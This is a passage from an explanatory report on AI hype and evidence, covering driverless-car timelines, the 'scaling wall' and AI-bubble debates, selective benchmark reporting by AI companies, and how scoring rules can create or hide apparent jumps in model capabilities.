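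The shape of the cycle also varies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that their hype patterns "vary a lot". Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover. If so, even a clear recovery in expectations would be weak evidence that a technology had matured.

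### Driverless cars

Driverless cars seem to fit the curve well. According to CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies*, in 2014, the 20th year of its charts, Gartner listed autonomous vehicles among the technologies that had recently reached their peak. The boldest promises with specific dates came soon afterwards. In December 2015 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have complete autonomy in about two years, and in 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* reported that leading carmakers and technology companies forecast widely available self-steering cars by 2020 and full autonomy less than five years later.

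Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, came closer than most but was late. In October 2018, Slashdot's *Fully Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Due Out This Year, Alarming Critics* relayed a report that the company would open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix within three months. The service started that December, but with safety drivers behind the wheel. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

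Other companies gave up. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. Investors once valued Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, at $30 billion. It had about 400 vehicles in San Francisco in 2023, but California suspended its permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* reported that Waymo had over a quarter of San Francisco's rideshare market by 2026, and that driverless cars had brought the city to a halt during blackouts in December 2025. Tesla was much further behind in California. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog by a critic of the company, described sightings of Tesla's two-seat CyberCab with a human driving, because the state treated Tesla's software as driver assistance.

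Driverless cars went through a peak, a trough and a partial recovery, but took much longer than Gartner's typical times. Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the whole cycle, and its 2003 guide gave five to eight years for a normal technology. Twelve years after the reported peak, driverless taxis were a large business in some cities and absent from most. The recovery was also limited mainly to companies that survived the trough, so investors who held on to Argo AI did not benefit from it.

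A bet from 2010 shows how much the verdict on a prediction depends on the exact claim. The economics writer Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, and the journalist Timothy Lee bet him $500 that she would. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) records the terms. Avent would win if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The service had to be generally available, and nobody could help guide the car from inside or remotely.

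The bet ended in March 2026, and Lee won. His reasons in 2010, quoted in National Review, included cautious regulators, lawsuits against carmakers, and the time it takes to bring a dangerous product to market. The result doesn't show which of these obstacles mattered most. It also doesn't show that driverless cars had failed, because the bet required a trip from Washington to Philadelphia, so a taxi service in San Francisco didn't count. Slightly different terms, such as a ride across any large American city, would have given Avent a much better chance.

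The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have a stricter bet. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* sets the stake at $10,000 for charity. Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, passengers in major cities can use commercial cars that do all the driving in nearly all conditions.

### The expected third winter

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI companies were running into a "scaling wall". The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it.

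The reports were probably right about this method. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it did worse at competition mathematics than the company's smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but many readers still took the reports to mean that AI as a whole would soon stop improving.

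By Lee's figures, GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take people 4 minutes, and the full version of o1, released in December 2024, could do tasks that take them 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, 18 times o1's figure after 14 months. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours would be more than seven times o1's estimate, so this measure shows no plateau in the period when reports of a wall had led people to expect one.

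GPT-5 produced another round of disappointment in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert, but many users saw only a modest improvement and wanted an older model back. The New Yorker ran an article by Cal Newport titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Yet Lee puts GPT-5 at about 3 hours, more than four times o1's figure from eight months earlier.

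Release schedules probably explain part of the gap between the reaction to GPT-5 and the measurements. The time horizon rose about 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but users had already received much of that increase through the reasoning models released in between. They compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the week before, so it looked like a small step. The measurements may also not have covered what users cared about, since people who mostly want conversation or help with writing may notice little benefit from a model that can complete longer programming tasks. METR's mixed results from November 2026 are consistent with both explanations.

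### Prices, expectations and progress

Talk of a coming winter often combines three things that can fall separately: share prices and investment, public expectations, and technical progress.

In January 2025, share prices fell because of technical progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that its chatbot could match models that had cost far more to develop, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier of those chips, lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, in a day. In August 2025, public expectations fell after GPT-5's release, but investors stayed confident. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July and $5 trillion in October.

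Spending can also rise while a technology is running into serious limits, as it did with expert systems in the mid-1980s.

Share prices can fall while AI companies' profits rise, because prices depend on the profits investors expect. Suppose a company earns $10 a share, and investors expect that to triple to $30 and pay ten times the expected figure, or $300. If they later expect earnings only to double to $20, the same multiple gives a price of $200, which is a third lower.

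Over several years the three are connected. Investment pays for the computing power that helps drive AI progress, so a long funding shortage would probably slow that progress. The effect would take time, because companies could keep using the data centres and chips they had already bought.

### The argument over an AI bubble

A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what future earnings can justify. People who think AI is in a bubble point first to the size of the spending. Tom's Hardware, citing a Financial Times count, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that AI investment was about 3.6% of US gross domestic product, compared with 2.2% for the railways of the 1800s and 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003.

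Revenue is growing quickly but is much smaller than planned spending. Axios reported on 29 September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters in August. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they are higher than what a fast-growing company has received in the past twelve months. They total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend.

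That comparison is too harsh in one way, because data centres last for several years and also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But revenue is not profit, and OpenAI said in November 2025 that it expected annual losses through 2028. Around then, Altman put the company's data-centre commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, which averages $175 billion a year, or two and a half times the revenue that Axios reported.

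Critics also object to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker records $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for an AI service. In September 2025, Nvidia announced an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was planning data centres full of Nvidia chips. These deals make suppliers' sales a weaker sign of demand for AI, though they don't mean the demand is fake. If the AI company fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a large customer.

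Debt has made a downturn more dangerous. The largest technology companies used to pay for most of their expansion with their own cash, but in 2026 they sold large amounts of long-term bonds. On 8 October the annual cost of insuring Oracle's five-year debt against default reached a record 2.61% of the amount insured.

The main argument against a bubble is that the profits are real. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs has argued that rising profits support the gains in the largest AI companies' shares, and that these shares are priced well below dot-com levels relative to expected earnings. Morgan Stanley's analysts found that the median cash flow and capital reserves of the top 500 US companies were about three times higher than in past bubbles. Demand for AI computing also exceeded supply in October 2026, which is evidence against the idea that companies were building data centres nobody wanted.

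These are good reasons to think the largest companies could survive a crash, but weaker evidence that current prices are right. Much of Nvidia's profit comes from other companies' spending on data centres, so its profit could fall quickly if they cut back. A low price relative to expected earnings is reassuring only if the expectations are roughly correct.

Some markets have already fallen sharply. South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, lost about 44% in 40 days in June and July 2026. China's STAR50 technology index dropped 40% between July and October. On 20 November the US S&P 500 closed 10% below its record.

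A method that correctly identifies bubbles may still be poor at predicting when they will crash. Marco Grotteria and Phillip Othen (2026) used language models to analyse about 486,000 market-related articles from The Economist, going back to 1843, and put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at about 97%. Across the historical record, however, the bubble reports implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, while crashes followed 5.7% of the time, so the reports overstated the short-term risk by a factor of about 3.5.

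A crash also wouldn't show whether the technology works. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2025 that he expected AI to pay off overall, as cars and televisions had, though most people involved in those industries "didn't do well". Internet companies' shares collapsed after 2000, but internet use kept growing every year.

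## Who gains from a steep graph and how results are selected for display

Companies have to raise the money for an AI boom before they can show what the technology will earn, so they raise much of it on expectations. The sociology of expectations studies how such expectations influence a technology's development, whether or not they come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when it needs continued investment but nobody has demonstrated its value. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject.

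Harro van Lente, one of their co-authors, had described in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, how a promise can turn into a requirement. Someone predicts that a technology will reach a certain level. Funders then support researchers who aim for that level, and other companies plan products that depend on it. The prediction has become a target, and withdrawing it would hurt everyone who relied on it.

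Moore's law is the usual example of a partly self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. He later changed the rate to every two years. The chip industry eventually wrote shared roadmaps with target dates based on the trend, and a company that fell behind them could expect to lose business to one that kept up. The trend roughly held for decades, partly because so many companies were working to meet it, so a forecast can benefit the people who make it and still turn out to be accurate.

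### Who benefits from high expectations

AI developers have the most obvious interest in a steep graph because it helps them raise money for data centres. Chipmakers, lenders and power companies then make plans that assume more growth. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, adds that a top benchmark score can win customers and help with hiring, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027.

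Researchers have a similar interest when they apply for grants, as Moravec admitted when describing his colleagues' promises to DARPA. Journalists get a better story from a breakthrough than from a small improvement, though a crash is a good story too. Governments can use a steep graph to justify a national programme, especially if a rival country seems to be ahead. AI safety organisations depend on donors who think powerful AI is coming fairly soon, and rapid progress makes their work look more urgent.

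Professional sceptics also have incentives. Some sell books, newsletters and talks about the limits of AI, and a person known for saying that a method will fail may find it embarrassing to change sides. Others have a financial interest in a competing approach. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company developing an alternative to large language models, so he would probably benefit if investors lost confidence in those models.

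None of these interests shows that a particular graph is wrong. A company with a very good model would publish a high score, but so would a company that had tested a mediocre model until it got a lucky result. METR has an interest in people taking AI progress seriously, but it also publishes wide confidence intervals and warns readers not to apply its graph to all jobs. A motive is a good reason to look for what the publisher left out, usually by tracing a result from the slide back to the test.

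### Choosing which results count

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

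*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that some companies privately tested several unreleased variants of a model and could then publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

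Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* will on average beat the mean by:

- 1.5 × *s* for 10 variants
- 1.9 × *s* for 20 variants
- 2.2 × *s* for 50 variants

The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on *s*, and the two sides disagree about its value. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies an *s* of about 27. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants, which would need an *s* of about 65.) LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests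 and 3,000 votes, which implies an *s* of about 5.

LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched contests, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. However, a company would normally submit variants that actually differ. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is partly right, but the winning variant is the one Arena voters like best, and it may be no better at anything else.

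Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The difference is almost certainly noise, but a company that can hide the lower score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Testing different versions is closer to what a company would do in practice, but a single pair is weak evidence for any particular value of *s*.

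LMArena's strongest reply is that people keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the right value. This doesn't help much with launch-day headlines, which use the early score. LMArena also pointed out that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit variants. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with LMArena's first response because it didn't address the point he found most interesting, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

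Both sides had a stake in the argument. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt its models were getting too few contests. LMArena's operators were turning the leaderboard into a company.

Private testing also gives companies prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

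Companies can also leave out tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that the model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, but OpenAI used only the 477 that it had validated on its own infrastructure. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5%. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500, so the missing problems could have reversed the order. GPT-5 would be unlikely to fail all 23, but a 0.4-point lead is too small to rank the models reliably when they were tested on different sets of problems.

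Companies also choose which benchmarks to put first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three tests. In tables further down, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI disclosed these numbers, but anyone who read only the introduction would have expected a much bigger lead.

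### Choosing the test conditions

The 99.9% headline score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The scoring compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so a model that solves a game with many wasted moves gets less credit.

An AI model needs a harness to play these games. A harness is software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises long conversations so the model can continue them.

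Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extra reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had made its case for the adapter's features about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that these settings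 match how people use its models in its products.

ARC Prize responds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness lets people compare models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. Someone buying a system for long tasks may reasonably care more about the adapter result, since any developer can turn those features on.

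The problem is that OpenAI's table compares scores from different harnesses. It lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness, while the other two scores come from the Standard harness. intenex, a commenter on a technology forum, quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would get roughly 30% with OpenAI's harness. That estimate is second-hand, but it fits the 38.3% on the public games.

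| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Preserved reasoning and compaction | about 30% (estimate) | 99.9% |

The improvement across each row is very large, about 55 percentage points in one and 70 in the other. OpenAI's comparison runs diagonally, from 7.8% to 99.9%, a gain of 92 points. On a graph over time, such a diagonal comparison would make the line steeper by adding the effect of a better harness to the effect of a better model. If every point used the same harness, a generous one could raise all the scores without exaggerating the trend.

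The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the diagonal comparison had spread widely in the press, and The Next Web admitted there that its own launch coverage had used the comparison without the caveat. The article also reported that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so differences between harnesses may also explain part of the gap between Astra and its competitor.

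OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the results. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize called Astra a major step forward but said it was not claiming it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The Provider Adapter result is good evidence that Astra can learn small, closed worlds about as efficiently as people can, but Brockman's claim is much broader.

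Some of the numbers also changed around the time of the launch. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table shows 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. OpenAI's page discloses that it reports the highest score at any setting.

Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found several more changes. Astra's listed rate of hallucinations, or made-up answers, on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI.

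OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had been correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because companies are often still settling the model version and test setup just before a launch. Several numbers went back to their original values, which is at least as consistent with confusion as with a plan to mislead.

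### Drawing the picture

Even a correct score can end up on a misleading chart. A slide in OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream in August 2025 compared results on SWE-bench Verified. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) showed that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. It was also shorter than the bar for 52.8%.

The 69.1% was the score of o3, an older OpenAI model, and the 52.8% was GPT-5's score without extended reasoning. The slide therefore made GPT-5 without extended reasoning look better than o3, even though it scored lower. On a second slide, about how often models deceive users, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0 but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4. Here the GPT-5 label was wrong, and OpenAI's written announcement gave the figure as 16.5%.

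Sam Altman called the mistake in OpenAI's charts a "mega chart screwup". According to Futurism's *Off the Charts*, OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals stayed in the livestream. Viewers could spot the mistake because each bar had a number above it. There is no good evidence that anyone did this on purpose, and a deliberate distortion would probably have been less obvious.

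An accurately drawn chart can also exaggerate a difference. GPT-5's full score of 74.9% is 8% higher than o3's 69.1%. On an axis that starts at 65% instead of zero, GPT-5's bar would be about 2.4 times as tall as o3's.

### False claims of AI use

All these examples involve a real model and a real test. Some companies have claimed AI abilities they didn't have or had never tested, and US regulators have punished a few of them.

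In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their data to help choose investments, but the commission found that the firm didn't have the capabilities it claimed. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

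The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

These cases were fairly simple because the regulators could show that a capability or a test didn't exist. A company that publishes its best real score and explains the conditions in a footnote would be much harder to punish. The fines were also small compared with what AI companies can raise from investors, so they probably don't deter much.

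### What changes when outsiders can check

Some independent tests have produced much lower scores than developers announced. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while other models scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its creator, the research institute Epoch AI, to keep the funding secret until the announcement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The gap shows that customers got a weaker result than the announcement suggested, but it doesn't prove that the first score was false, because the released model differed from the announced one and OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different set of problems.

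The correction didn't change the direction of the trend. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Selection can badly distort a single point on a graph even when the line through many points is roughly right.

Meta similarly promoted a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower on the same leaderboard. Forlini notes that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that LeCun later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

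Independent testing has limits too. An outside tester can choose a harness that makes a model look worse than it is in normal use, which was OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3. Tests are also expensive. Running Astra at six reasoning settings with both harnesses cost about $359,000, based on the costs ARC Prize lists. Outside testers often also need the developer's cooperation, and METR published its report on Anthropic with redactions.

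Publishing results for each task takes less work and lets other people redo the analysis. Fithian could re-examine METR's time horizons because the task data were available. OpenAI used ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Sol's 38.3% is about 10 points below that estimate, a smaller gap than readers might expect from the statement that humans can solve every game.

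Reporting even the number of tasks in a test helps readers judge the result. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra didn't give this number for the hallucination test. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and about 0.6 with 5,000. Without knowing the number of questions, readers can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance.

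Fixing the test and the measure of success in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

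Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including permanently publishing every submitted score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Both changes give readers more information, but a company can still put only its best score on a slide.

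New test questions can change scores a great deal. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so these drops don't show how much of the original scores came from training on the old flaws.

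## How the choice of scale and test can create or hide a bend

A company can publish every result it has and still produce a misleading curve, because the shape of a capability graph depends on what counts as success on the test. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it has the same chance *p* of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. At 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy per step, it completes about 1%, 12%, 36% and 82% of such tasks.

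The same assumptions give the length of task that a model completes half the time. Setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives:

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points multiplies the length by ten. When errors are rare, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

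The table follows an imaginary model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on 20-step tasks | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.004% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 5 | 98.75% | 78% | 55 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 88% | 111 |

A graph of accuracy per step would seem to show progress slowing, with gains of 20 points, then 10, then 5. A graph of success on 20-step tasks would be flat at first, rise steeply after year 1 and slow down again after year 4. The number of steps roughly doubles every year, so it makes a hockey stick on a linear axis and a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one. All of these graphs would be accurate, and the model improved at a steady pace.

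Even the date of the take-off depends on the test. If the tasks had 100 steps instead of 20, success would still be below 1% in year 3 and would not reach 53% until year 6, about two years later than on the shorter tasks.

### When errors are not independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They stated that it assumes every step is equally hard for the model and a single mistake ruins the task. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, which makes the formula's estimates too low. For example, a model that errs on 1% of steps but fixes half of its errors in time would last about 138 steps instead of 69. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, which makes the estimates too high.

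To measure this, they designed a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

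The researchers then edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger models. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, at least in the Qwen3 family, so the constant-error formula may fit reasoning models better than older ones.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini about 99.81%. A test of single additions would hardly distinguish these two models, although GPT-5 could handle sums 18 times longer. Adding numbers is an artificial task that ordinary software does perfectly, and the researchers describe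 success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) provides some evidence from harder problems. Holmes and Schmitt analysed AI attempts at 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming. They used the times of the five fastest human solvers as a measure of length, and tested whether success fell by a constant factor for each extra unit of human time. After the problems were grouped into bins, this curve typically explained 92% of the variation. Grouping hides much of the difference between individual problems, so the fit looks better than it would problem by problem. Holmes and Schmitt treat the constant error rate as a simple starting point, not a literal account of how models fail.

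### The dispute over emergent abilities

From 2022 onwards, researchers argued about whether sudden jumps on capability graphs were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored close to zero on short sums, while versions with 13 billion or more did much better. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can forecast them by extending the line from smaller models, and a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

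Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. A rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement, and they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

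A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could account for many of the jumps. When they rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits needed changing, the jump became a smooth rise. In the 20-step example above, the average number of wrong steps falls steadily, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

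Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the small models' true accuracy was above zero. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. With more questions, they could see the small models improving.

Their third argument came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none for a multiple-choice answer. This would be stronger evidence if it accounted for how often BIG-Bench uses each rule, because most of the abilities would appear under the common rules anyway. The paper said explicitly that it did not rule out real emergent abilities.

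*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objected that some tasks still show jumps under the gentler scoring. It also criticised the statistic used to detect jumps, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that would remain under any scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, their models stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, bent at about the same point. Scores rose gradually after that, so this is better evidence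 for a real bend than for a sudden leap.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a further complication with multiple-choice tests: a model's score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises one wrong answer from 5% to 25%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. Forecasting how both probabilities will change is much harder than forecasting the correct answer's alone.

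Chance in training can also produce a jump. Developers start training from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition from hundreds of different random starts. At many sizes, the models split into two groups: those that had learned to add longer numbers than those in training, and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. But graphs that compare model sizes usually show only one training run per size. If the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 95%, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold.

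Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU after partly resetting and retraining a small language model 80 times, and it remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That is a real change, but a much less impressive one than suddenly acquiring knowledge of history or law.

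Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, came closest to showing what happens inside a model. They followed small models through training and measured the probability each gave to the correct next word on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different time for each random start. The rise coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied this attention pattern into a version saved just before the jump, they recovered much of the missing performance.

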